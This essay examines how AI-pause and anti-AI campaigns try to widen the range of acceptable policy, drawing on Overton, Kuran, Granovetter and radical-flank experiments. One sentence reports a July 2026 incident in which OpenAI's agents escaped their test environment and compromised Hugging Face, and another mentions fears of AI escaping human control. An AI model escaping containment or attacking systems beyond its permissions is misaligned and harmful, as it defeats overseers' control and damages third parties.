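# How advocacy movements shift the range of acceptable AI policy, and whether they can change the pace of AI development

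## The campaigns, their demands and the meaning of pace

Since 2023 a loose collection of advocacy movements has campaigned to slow, pause or prohibit the development of the most capable artificial intelligence, known as frontier AI. Their supporters include AI researchers, parents, trade unionists and residents of towns where companies want to build data centres. Few of these supporters can pass a law or halt a training run themselves, so they depend on legislatures, planning boards and company heads to act. Much of their strategy rests on the idea that politicians back only policies that voters already consider reasonable, and that outsiders can change what voters consider reasonable. This set of policies is usually called the Overton window or, more plainly, the acceptable range.

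### Overton's window

Joseph Overton was an engineer who became senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he made a prop to explain what a think tank is for. Michigan Capitol Confidential describes it as a yellow legal pad with the numbers 0 to 100 down the side and a piece of plastic with a window that showed only 30 to 60. If the numbers are tax rates, a politician who cares about re-election will consider a rate between 30 and 60 per cent, and anyone who wants a rate of 20 per cent has to move the window first. Overton called this the "window of political possibilities", and colleagues later named it after him.

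His reasoning starts from legislators' self-interest. As Russell (2006) explains in the centre's earliest article on the idea for general readers, legislators who stray too far from what constituents believe risk losing office, so most won't do it, even for a policy they privately think best. Lobbying for a proposal outside the range therefore fails, and a group should instead work on changing the public's beliefs, which legislators will then follow. The Mackinac Center's *A Brief Explanation of The Overton Window* describes politicians as "more followers than they are leaders". The centre accepts that a politician can move the range by endorsing something outside it, but regards this as rare and gives more weight to families, churches, the media and social movements.

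Overton's favourite example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s a politician there could propose small changes to the rules on home schooling but could not seriously consider charter schools. By the time Russell wrote, charter schools were well established. The other edge of the range had moved too, so a politician who wanted to restrict home schooling now ran a risk.

The six-step ladder that often accompanies the window came later, from Joshua Treviño, a Republican operative who worked at another free-market think tank. In a 2006 blog post, which Daily Kos reproduced at length, he listed the stages an idea passes through: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular, policy. He put home schooling at "popular", tuition tax credits at "sensible" and school vouchers at "acceptable", and noted that vouchers had recently lost badly in Michigan. He did not think the defeat contradicted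 his ranking. In a follow-up note, he stressed that the method creates political possibilities but does not by itself win elections or pass legislation, which he thought critics kept missing.

The *Daily Kos* post also argues that when a party voices extreme positions, and is criticized for it, positions that used to look radical start to look moderate by comparison. This claim is easy to mistake for Overton's. Overton's colleague Joseph Lehman, who developed the concept after him, says in The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window* that a shift always involves persuading people to prefer, or at least accept, the new policy. Whether extreme demands help moderate ones by contrast is a different question, about radical flanks, the parts of a movement whose demands or tactics go further than those of its moderate groups. Answering it requires separate evidence.

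The concept is awkward to apply to AI for two reasons. First, Lehman concedes that the exact edges of the range are a judgment call, so observers have to infer them from what politicians dare to propose and whether they survive politically. Second, Overton's model requires a single scale from less government to more, and AI policies don't fit neatly on one. A voter could want suicide-risk tests for chatbots, no data centre in the county, or a treaty against training larger models, and think the other two absurd. It is probably better to picture several ranges that can move independently.

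### What the campaigns ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatories, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories would lift the prohibition only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The nonprofit asked for much less in March 2023, when its open letter proposed a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

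The campaign group ControlAI also wants a prohibition, but its *Superintelligent AI* page defines the term differently, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The group mainly targets legislators. By its own count, it has briefed more than 400 of them in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign.

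PauseAI's demand would restrict companies sooner than a ban on superintelligence would. The October 2024 version of its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) asks for a halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. Individual countries, above all the United States, can begin the pause, but the group thinks it has to become global because no country or company will give up its competitive advantage for long while others continue. OpenAI has since reached GPT-6 Astra, so the threshold, read literally, would now forbid every new frontier model. Under a ban on superintelligence, companies could keep training larger models for years by arguing that none of them was superintelligent yet. How much that matters depends on how the law defines superintelligence.

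The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, has tried to specify what a global halt would require. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, outlines a treaty modeled on arms control that would ban large-scale training, restrict research, and set up an international body to monitor both. He acknowledges that verification would be hard, partly because benign and dangerous AI work can be difficult to tell apart.

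Stop the AI Race asks for much less and asks it of company heads. On the event page for its March 2026 march in San Francisco, the group demanded only that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other lab does the same. By the summer it had tightened the wording. The writer Robin Sloan, who joined a later march, quotes a version in which the other labs must "credibly" pause too, and he admired the demand because a company could meet it. SFist (2026) noted that the group did not spell out what anyone should accomplish during the pause. According to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, leaving out the technical details helped the organiser, Michaël Trazzi, hold a larger coalition together, and about 200 people came, compared with closer to 25 at earlier American AI safety protests. Trazzi later also called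 on San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within the city.

Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition fronted by popular video creators, is a softer version for a mass audience. It calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" but does not specify what should slow. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

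Other campaigners came to AI from older causes. Many of them joined the groups above in endorsing the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition drafted in New Orleans in January 2026. It repeats the institute's prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word. Its other provisions include testing chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children, and a principle that decisions about AI's role in transforming work need democratic support. The declaration's endorsers' page shows the logos of the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; the American Federation of Teachers; the child-safety groups Parents RISE! and Heat Initiative; and PauseAI, ControlAI and Evitable, another advocacy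 group. But signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so the teachers' logo is weak evidence that teachers will campaign for a ban on superintelligence, and even Evitable's signature is only a rough guide to its position.

Besides adding its signature, Heat Initiative has sued in San Francisco with the consumer group Public Citizen and two other organisations. According to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, the suit asks the court to stop five companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, from developing and releasing new models. The complaint relies on catastrophic risk, but when Heat Initiative's chief executive explained why her group joined, she began with the harm chatbots have already done to children.

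Local opponents of data centres usually want something narrower still, which is to keep them out of their own area. In September 2025, more than a hundred people spoke against a billion-dollar project at a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. The meeting ran past two in the morning. *Understanding AI* reports that almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have tried to connect these local objections to the national debate with a bill to ban data-centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation.

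### Where they disagree

These groups all oppose the AI industry, but they often disagree about what is wrong with it. PauseAI and MIRI fear that AI will escape human control and kill everyone. Some people on the left dismiss that warning as industry hype, while some AI safety advocates think complaints about AI's water use are greatly exaggerated, as does *Understanding AI*. When PauseAI held a London protest in February 2026 with a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug, one attendee who worries about extinction complained afterwards of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". The two camps also backed rival candidates in a North Carolina congressional primary in March. Sanders endorsed the challenger, while a super PAC led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported the incumbent, who narrowly won.

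People who agree about the danger still disagree about the remedy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, declined to sign the 2023 letter. He wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the problem and asked "for too little to solve it". Stop the AI Race has since taken the opposite approach, asking for a promise that requires nothing of a company until all its rivals have made it too.

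Opponents include technology executives, investors and writers who expect large benefits from AI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* records their main replies to a summer 2026 letter from AI company staff and leaders. They argue that China would have no reason to wait, and that large companies call for safety rules to keep smaller competitors out. Another reply, from the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, is that if the signatories want to slow down, "they could just stop". This is a fair criticism of the signatories but not an argument against slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objects on principle, saying that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous.

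### What "slowing AI" can mean

Campaigners and their critics use "slow down" for at least four different things.

In the strict sense, slowing AI development means slowing the training of frontier models. Development pace is the speed at which the best AI systems become more capable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was referring to this pace when he wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Both larger training runs and better methods raise capability, which is presumably why Scher's treaty would restrict research as well as training.

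Slowing the release of models does not necessarily slow their development, because a company can hold back a finished model for months of tests while its researchers train the next one. The two are easy to conflate, and Trazzi's own campaigns have called for both. In September 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind to demand that Google stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to do the same, and six months later his march demanded a pause in developing them. The declaration's tests for chatbots would delay release but could leave training unaffected.

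Another kind of slowdown is slower building of data centres. These supply the computing power needed for training, so a moratorium may affect the pace of development, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Companies also use data centres to serve customers, and could prioritise training if capacity were limited. A developer blocked in Howell can apply in the next county, or abroad. Economists call this displacement leakage, and with enough of it a restriction changes little except where AI models are trained.

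Finally, slower adoption means that employers, schools and households take up AI less quickly. This matters a great deal to a union whose members' jobs are at stake. But if actors won a contract that kept AI out of every film studio in the country, the next frontier model would still arrive on schedule. Lost revenue might eventually shrink training budgets, but this would slow development only indirectly.

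### From campaign to pace

A movement can slow AI by political means only if three things happen in order. First, its campaign has to widen the range of acceptable policy so that, for example, a politician can back a pause without looking like a crank. Second, lawmakers have to use that freedom to pass a law, or a company has to restrain itself because it fears the law, its customers or its own staff. Third, the law or the restraint has to make frontier capability rise more slowly than it otherwise would.

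Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. School vouchers entered the range of acceptable policy in Michigan but still lost. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. When a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined, he answered "I think so." Trazzi counts that as a success for the hunger strike, but the answer did not commit DeepMind to anything. A law can also pass without slowing training, either because it governs release instead or because the training moves elsewhere.

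It is also hard to tell how much a campaign has shifted the range of acceptable policy, because other people and events shift it too. Lehman counts crises among the significant causes and gives the example of the pandemic, when governments imposed closures and travel bans within weeks that the public would not have tolerated before. AI has had shocks too, such as the incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. If politicians speak more freely about a pause after an event like that, the cause may be the campaigners, the event, or a combination in which the event had more effect because campaigners had a proposal ready.

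## How a policy becomes politically acceptable

A policy can become safe to back without anyone changing their mind, if the social penalty for backing it falls. The acceptable range can therefore widen without the persuasion that Lehman thought every shift required. Four processes could reduce that penalty. People may discover that others already agree with them. Respected figures may endorse the idea, which makes it safer for others to follow. An extreme proposal may make a milder one look moderate. News organisations may start covering the idea as a dispute between reasonable people, after previously ignoring or mocking it. The evidence is much better for the discovery of hidden agreement than for the other three.

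### Learning that others already agree

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) asks why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. He describes how the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure sixteen months before the monarchy ended. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was running the revolution from exile in France, was hardly more confident that the Shah would fall. A month before the Shah fled, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

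Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, in which people publicly state a view that differs from the one they hold in private. He defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot. What people say in public depends on that preference, on how others will reward or punish them for the side they take, and on how much they dislike saying what they don't believe. The reputational reward for joining a side grows with its apparent size. When the opposition to a government seems to grow a little, the people who most dislike the government switch sides, which makes the opposition larger still and makes switching easier for the next group. Those who sincerely like the government hold out longest, because switching would compromise their integrity the most.

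A government that most people privately hate can therefore look solid until a minor event sets off open opposition. Afterwards its fall looks inevitable, because people now voice grievances they had hidden. Kuran applied this argument to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). In the online magazine Persuasion, he has extended it to Donald Trump's 2016 victory and the Brexit vote. Those two cases are less convincing, because pollsters can miss a close result for reasons other than hidden preferences.

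His model also fits voters better than legislators because it assumes that individuals ignore their own effect on the outcome. That is sensible for one citizen among millions but less so for a senator whose vote might decide a bill.

### One hundred legislators

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already modeled such cascades mathematically in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, a person's threshold is the number of others who have to act before that person will. His example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice whose downsides depend on how many others make it.

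Suppose a legislature has 100 members, and each would endorse a pause in AI development once enough colleagues had done so. One member has a threshold of 0 and will endorse a pause alone. A second has a threshold of 1, a third has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first member's endorsement is enough for the second to join, those two endorsements are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 endorse a pause.

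If the member whose threshold was 1 were slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 2, the first member would still speak, but nobody would be willing to be second, and the total would stay at one. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, so an opinion poll would show no difference between the two legislatures. But a journalist would report a unanimous call for a pause in the first legislature and a single fringe supporter in the second.

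In general, if r(t) is the share who have endorsed by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. The process stops when the share who have endorsed equals the share willing to endorse at that level. A gap higher up the scale stops it later. If the only member with a threshold of 50 moved to 51, for example, the count would stop at 50 endorsements.

Private support is therefore a poor guide to public endorsement. If all 100 members of a legislature had a threshold of 1, each would be far keener on a pause than the average member in the original example, yet none would speak, because each would be waiting for someone else to go first. By the same logic, public endorsement can shift suddenly, and observers may be wrong to conclude that legislators have all changed their minds. Granovetter warned against inferring what a group's members want from what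 the group does.

It is unclear how much of this fragility would survive in a real legislature. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that people in Granovetter's model never deviate from their thresholds. They simulated people who sometimes joined too early or held back too long, with an error rate averaging about 3 per cent across the range of possible situations. Their groups of 100 had thresholds scattered around an average of 25, in a pattern Granovetter had identified as especially unstable. Without errors, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. Every group reached it within 25 rounds when errors were allowed, because someone eventually joined early and filled the gap in thresholds.

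In groups of ten, the same errors made outcomes only slightly more predictable. Small groups have larger gaps between their members' thresholds and fewer people who might fill them by accident. This suggests that a committee could remain stuck because it lacks one willing member, even when a full chamber would not. Both models are simulations, and neither was tested on legislators, who watch donors, party leaders and voters as well as one another. Many legislators may count only endorsements from their own party, which would make the relevant group smaller and easier to stall.

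### Experiments on what people will say in public

In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, the economists Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) tested the central claim on 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. They offered each person an extra dollar to authorise a donation, at the researchers' expense, to an organisation that wants to reduce immigration sharply, and quoted its founder on the need for a "European-American majority". Beforehand, half the participants read that Trump had won Pittsburgh's metropolitan area in 2016, and the other half read that Hillary Clinton had won its county. Both statements were true. The researchers also promised half the participants anonymity and led the rest to think that their names and decisions might appear on a website for other local participants.

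Among people who read about Clinton's win, 30 per cent donated in private but only 20 per cent in public. Among those who read about Trump's, the figures were 31 and 33 per cent. Because private willingness hardly differed, reading about Trump's win seems to have made people who were already hostile to immigrants more willing to show it, rather than making anyone more hostile. The Trump group also thought anti-immigrant views were more common, guessing on average that 50 per cent of Pittsburgh voters agreed with strongly anti-immigrant statements, against 43 per cent in the Clinton group. Bursztyn and colleagues treat these guesses with caution because they collected them after the donation, when participants might have been justifying themselves.

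The Pittsburgh results alone don't show whether a Trump victory removed a stigma or a Clinton victory created one. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, from the weeks around the 2016 election, supports the first explanation. Before the vote, people who had not been told about Trump's popularity donated less when a surveyor could see their choice. After he won, the difference disappeared.

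Their other main experiment tested how people judge donors to the anti-immigration group. About 1,800 Democrats each split two dollars with someone who had donated to it. They gave significantly more to a person who had donated publicly in an area that Trump won than to one who had done so where Clinton won. The economists attribute this to a public donation in a Trump area being weaker evidence of the donor's beliefs, because the donor may just have been fitting in. If this carries over to legislators, the sixtieth to endorse a pause would be less likely to look like a zealot than the second, because the sixtieth might just be following the crowd.

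A court ruling can send a similar signal. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, followed 1,063 people from March 2015 until four weeks after the late June ruling that established a right to same-sex marriage across the United States. Participants' own opinions did not shift, but their estimates of how many other Americans supported same-sex marriage rose immediately after the ruling, among both liberals and conservatives.

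Tankard and Paluck also ran an experiment before the ruling, with more than 1,600 participants according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some read a fake expert opinion that the court would probably rule in favour of gay marriage, and others read that it probably wouldn't. In this experiment, personal attitudes moved along with perceived norms, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*. So the claim that only perceptions move rests mainly on what happened around the actual ruling. The actual ruling is the more realistic test, but it had no comparison group living in a country without the ruling.

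Over longer periods, laws seem to change what people think. *Same-Sex Marriage and Attitudes Toward Sexual Minorities* links legal recognition of same-sex couples to a rise of 3.6 percentage points in the share of people who agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. The rise appeared only after the laws took effect. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes American data in which anti-gay bias fell about twice as fast once a state had legalised same-sex marriage itself, but rose in the 15 states on which the Supreme Court imposed it. Overton's sequence, in which public opinion changes first and the law follows, can evidently also run in reverse, but changing the law first can produce a backlash where people feel that outsiders imposed the decision.

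### Politicians' mistakes about voters

Politicians have to guess what voters will tolerate, and they often guess badly. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) collected 3,765 survey responses from American politicians, mostly state legislators and candidates, in 2012 and 2014. They asked how many constituents supported policies on nine issues, then compared the answers with estimates of opinion in each district. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were much more conservative than they really were. On gun control, the error exceeded 20 percentage points. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average believed constituents opposed it by three to one.

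A likely cause is who contacts legislators. In 2008 Republican citizens were 39 per cent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. Broockman and Skovron also cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls, or a single poll of constituents, changed how legislators voted.

If lawmakers mostly follow public opinion, they follow an inaccurate impression of it, so a campaign might widen the range of policies they think voters will accept by making existing supporters more visible. This is probably the easiest thing an advocacy movement can do, but opponents can do it too. An industry that organises more calls to lawmakers than the movement does can make a popular policy look politically dangerous, and the errors Broockman and Skovron measured came after years in which conservative groups had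 worked hard to fill town halls.

Better information may not be enough. The political scientist Adam Thal found that politicians overestimate their constituents' financial struggles but don't change their opinions when researchers correct them, according to Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*. His finding only partly supports this concern, because it is about voters' living conditions rather than what they want. The same programme covered Alexander Furnas's finding that officials, lobbyists and media figures tend to assume the public shares their views. A staff member who thinks a pause is absurd will probably assume that voters do too.

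### Endorsements by respected figures

In Granovetter's simplest model everyone counts the same, so a celebrated scientist has no more effect than a backbencher. Kuran's model is more realistic on this point because it gives each person a weight, so a lieutenant in the capital matters more than a peasant in a remote region. An endorsement from someone with a large weight can keep support spreading past a gap that would otherwise have stopped it. Kuran describes leaders as people who are unusually able to notice that a dominant position is weak and to show others that it is.

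Prominent people can also make a view safer to express by not punishing those who hold it. If a party leader doesn't object when a colleague proposes pausing AI development, others learn that proposing a pause won't end their careers, even though the leader hasn't endorsed the idea.

Perceived support for same-sex marriage may have risen after the court's ruling because a respected institution had endorsed it, or because Americans saw the celebrations, including weddings, parades and a White House lit in rainbow colours. The 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion helps to separate these explanations, because the court and the loudest public reaction pointed in opposite directions. Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, interviewed a panel of Americans before a draft of the decision leaked, after the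 leak and after the official ruling. Personal opinions about abortion again did not directly change, but people came to think that more of their fellow citizens supported abortion rights, the opposite of what the court's endorsement should have produced.

Members of the research team had reported the early results in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*. The shift after the leak was about half as large as the one in 2015, and they suspected that people learn more from the public reaction than from the decision. The ruling also divided people's views of the court along party lines, which suggests that an endorser can lose authority by taking a position.

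None of this tests endorsements by individuals, which are what AI campaigns mostly collect. An individual's endorsement is better evidence that a position is politically safe when the endorser risks something by giving it. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, the pause campaigner Holly Elmore cites Mitt Romney's description of AI extinction risk as "our highest and most urgent national priority", but Romney had already left the Senate. The same statement from a sitting senator facing a primary would have been better evidence.

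### Extreme proposals that make others look moderate

The usual support for the contrast argument is an experiment in *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance* (Robert Cialdini and colleagues, 1975). The researchers stopped students on a university campus and asked them to work as unpaid counsellors to young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. When the students refused, the researchers made a much smaller request, to accompany a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with 17 per cent of those who heard only the zoo request. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique.

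Later reviews found that the effect was real but modest. *The Door-in-the-Face Influence Strategy* (O'Keefe and Hale, 1998) found that it was stronger when the same person made both requests with no delay between them. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (Feeley, Anker and Aloe, 2012) found that the technique made people more likely to say yes, but did not reliably make them more likely to do what they had promised.

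Cialdini thought the students agreed to the zoo trip because they felt they owed something to a person who had just made a concession, not because the trip looked small next to two years of counselling. His group tested this by having a different person make the second request. Agreement fell to about 10 per cent, below the 32 per cent among students who heard only the small request. This result is a problem for anyone who uses the experiment to defend radical demands in politics. When one group demands a permanent ban and a separate group asks for safety tests, the legislator hears from two requesters, and the moderate group has conceded nothing.

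A personal request is a weak model of policy for other reasons too. The student has to answer at once, face to face, and nobody is there to argue against the trip. Legislators can wait for months while opponents tell them that safety tests are the first step towards the ban. The student also gives up only their own afternoon, whereas a law binds people who took no part in the exchange.

There are fewer experiments with policy proposals. *Centrist by Comparison* (Gabor Simonovits, 2017) found in survey experiments that an extreme alternative made a milder policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it. This is more direct evidence for the contrast argument, since the effect doesn't depend on anyone repaying a concession. But survey respondents consider the options calmly, without associating the extreme one with a group they dislike or seeing that group block a road.

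### When journalists start to treat an idea as debatable

The journalism historian Daniel Hallin divided public discussion into three spheres in *The Uncensored War*, his 1986 book about coverage of Vietnam. In the sphere of consensus, journalists assume that everyone agrees and feel free to celebrate the shared view. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, they quote both sides and try to stay neutral. In the sphere of deviance, they ignore a view or treat it as ridiculous or dangerous. American broadcasting regulators once drew the line between legitimate controversy and deviance openly. The Fairness Doctrine required stations to air opposing opinions on public issues, but the regulator told them they didn't have to make room for Communists.

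A policy would be easier for politicians to support if it moved from deviance into legitimate controversy, because reporters would stop asking them how anyone could believe in it and start asking what the other side gets wrong. The move would also disadvantage views that used to enjoy consensus. If journalists begin to treat a pause in AI development as debatable, they have to treat the benefits of rapid development as debatable too.

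It is hard to tell whether media coverage or politicians' views change first. In Hallin's account of Vietnam, coverage became more critical largely because politicians in Washington had begun to disagree about the war. If that is typical, coverage changes mostly because the range of views among politicians has already widened, and a campaign that wins sympathetic headlines may not have caused the shift. The abortion study offers some evidence that coverage can come first. Clark and colleagues attribute a rise in perceived support for abortion rights to extensive coverage of opposition to the ruling. However, they did not vary the coverage, so protests or conversations among friends could have produced the same result.

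Hallin was also writing when a few television networks and newspapers reached most of the country. Today a pause in AI development can be presented as common sense to one audience and as a joke to another, and a politician may need only the first audience to win a primary. That makes it harder to define a single range of acceptable policies for the whole country.

### The circularity problem

All of this assumes that acceptability is separate from what politicians do, which critics of the Overton window can reasonably doubt. Suppose an observer decides that a pause has become acceptable because several senators now support it, and then explains their support by saying that a pause has become acceptable. The explanation is circular. No election result could disprove it either, because the observer can say that the range had moved if the senators keep their seats, or that they had misjudged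 it if they lose. Treviño may have been right to leave school vouchers in the same place on his ladder after their defeat in Michigan, but the ladder gave nobody a way to check.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring acceptability without relying on politicians' statements, preferably before politicians make them. One method, used in the Pittsburgh experiment, measures stigma directly as the gap between what people will do in private and in public. That gap was ten percentage points in the Clinton group, and there was no detectable gap in the Trump group. Someone could run the same experiment with donations to a group that campaigns for an AI pause. The method fails for a policy that almost nobody likes, which will show no gap because there is almost no private support to hide.

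Surveys can also compare what people think with what they believe others think. In 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. A large gap of this kind would suggest that a policy could become acceptable quickly once people learned what others actually thought. Researchers can also measure punishment, either with money, as in the two-dollar experiment, or by describing otherwise identical candidates to voters and checking whether the one who backs a pause loses support. To place a policy in one of Hallin's spheres, they can code whether reporters quote its supporters neutrally or mock them.

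These measurements need dates, because asking people afterwards what the range used to be is close to useless. Elmore argues that people forget they ever found a now-accepted idea unthinkable, and Kuran found much the same about revolutions.

Dated measurements can also help tell these processes apart. If legislators are learning about support that already exists, public endorsements of a pause should rise while anonymous support stays flat. If campaigners or events are persuading them, anonymous support should rise as well. And if a proposed ban is making a pause look moderate, people who have just heard about the ban should rate the pause as less extreme than people who haven't.

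## How radical groups affect support for moderate ones

People usually hear an extreme proposal from a particular group, and they may dislike that group. Their dislike could spread to everyone who wants something similar, or it could make more moderate groups look better. Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect, which is positive if the radicals help the moderates and negative if they harm them. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, measures how radical a group is by how legitimate outsiders consider its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. A group can therefore be radical to a congressional aide but not to a voter.

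Radicals could help moderates in two ways. The public may compare the groups and find the moderates reasonable. Or officials who want a disruption to end may decide to negotiate with the moderates, even if public opinion doesn't change. Radicals can also harm moderates through guilt by association. Opponents have an incentive to treat the groups as one, and a government that cracks down on the radicals may crack down on the moderates too.

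### Money for civil rights groups

Herbert Haines first looked for these effects in a 1984 study of the outside income of seven American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970, when part of the movement became more militant. White donors gave more to the moderate groups over this period, according to a summary by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest. If the militants had discredited the cause, we would expect those donors to have given less. The summary counts Martin Luther King's organisation as radical and the older NAACP as moderate, which shows how much these labels depend on the comparison.

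Donations are better evidence than survey answers because they cost the donor money. But Haines could not observe how much donors would have given without the militants, and white donors had other reasons to give more in those years, including televised violence against peaceful marchers. The donations also reveal little about ordinary voters. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) lists foundations, corporations, churches, unions and government among the sources of this income. A foundation might fund the NAACP because it would rather deal with lawyers than with riots. The sociologist J. Craig Jenkins, endorsing Haines's *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, wrote that radicals may provoke a backlash but help "by pressuring elites".

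### Experiments with invented groups

Causation could also run in the other direction. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that activists may turn to radical tactics because a moderate group is already getting all the attention. To rule this out, they invented protest groups and randomly varied what people read about them.

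In the first experiment, 1,116 people, split evenly between Republicans, Democrats and independents, read about two animal rights groups. Depending on the version they read, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human use of animals. Its members either marched peacefully and held teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence. The second group was peaceful and had modest aims in every version. Support for the second group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the first used radical tactics, compared with 5.01 when the first used peaceful ones.

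The second experiment, with 1,656 people, used climate groups. The radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group averaged 73 out of 100 when the other group did this and 69 when it didn't. In both experiments, the gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations. Party affiliation didn't affect its size.

Radical demands had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. Support was no higher when the other group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year than when it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years. Simpson and his co-authors suspect that the public judges activists more by what they do than by a carefully written mission statement.

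In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. Radical demands reduced the radical group's support even more, from 4.46 to 2.53. This could still benefit a movement overall, but only if the moderate group is the one that needs the support.

Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, and Simpson and colleagues concede that this makes people more likely to contrast them. With a longer gap, people might judge the moderates partly by their impression of the radicals. The experiment also included no opponent insisting that the groups were the same. Even so, the radicals may have hurt the moderates' image somewhat. Radical tactics led participants to think the moderate group was more widely supported, and once the researchers accounted for this,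 the remaining direct effect of those tactics on support for the moderates was negative.

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran similar experiments before seeing those results. They showed 485 people in Britain a fake newspaper article about students protesting against a university's plan to serve less sustainable food. Support for a peaceful group averaged 4.12 on a seven-point scale when a second group harassed people and injured a security guard, and 3.36 when the second group was peaceful too. This gain of half a standard deviation is more than three times what Simpson's team found.

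In their other experiment, 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking, and support for the moderates did not rise significantly. However, people supported a violent group less when it appeared beside a peaceful one than beside another violent one. The article said the two groups had split from a single movement, which the researchers suggest might explain the different result.

In *Replication of The Radical Flank* (2025), an unpublished study, Sebastian Kane at Stanford repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans. Support for the moderates rose by 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The study would probably have detected an effect as large as the original, but it was too small to reliably detect one as small as Simpson's, which would take roughly 1,600 participants. If radical tactics do have a general effect on support for moderates, it is safer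 to assume the smaller estimate.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Over a week in November 2022, supporters of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, repeatedly stopped traffic on London's M25 motorway by climbing gantries above it. Social Change Lab, which knew the dates in advance, had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 British adults before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Sustainability*, reports the study.

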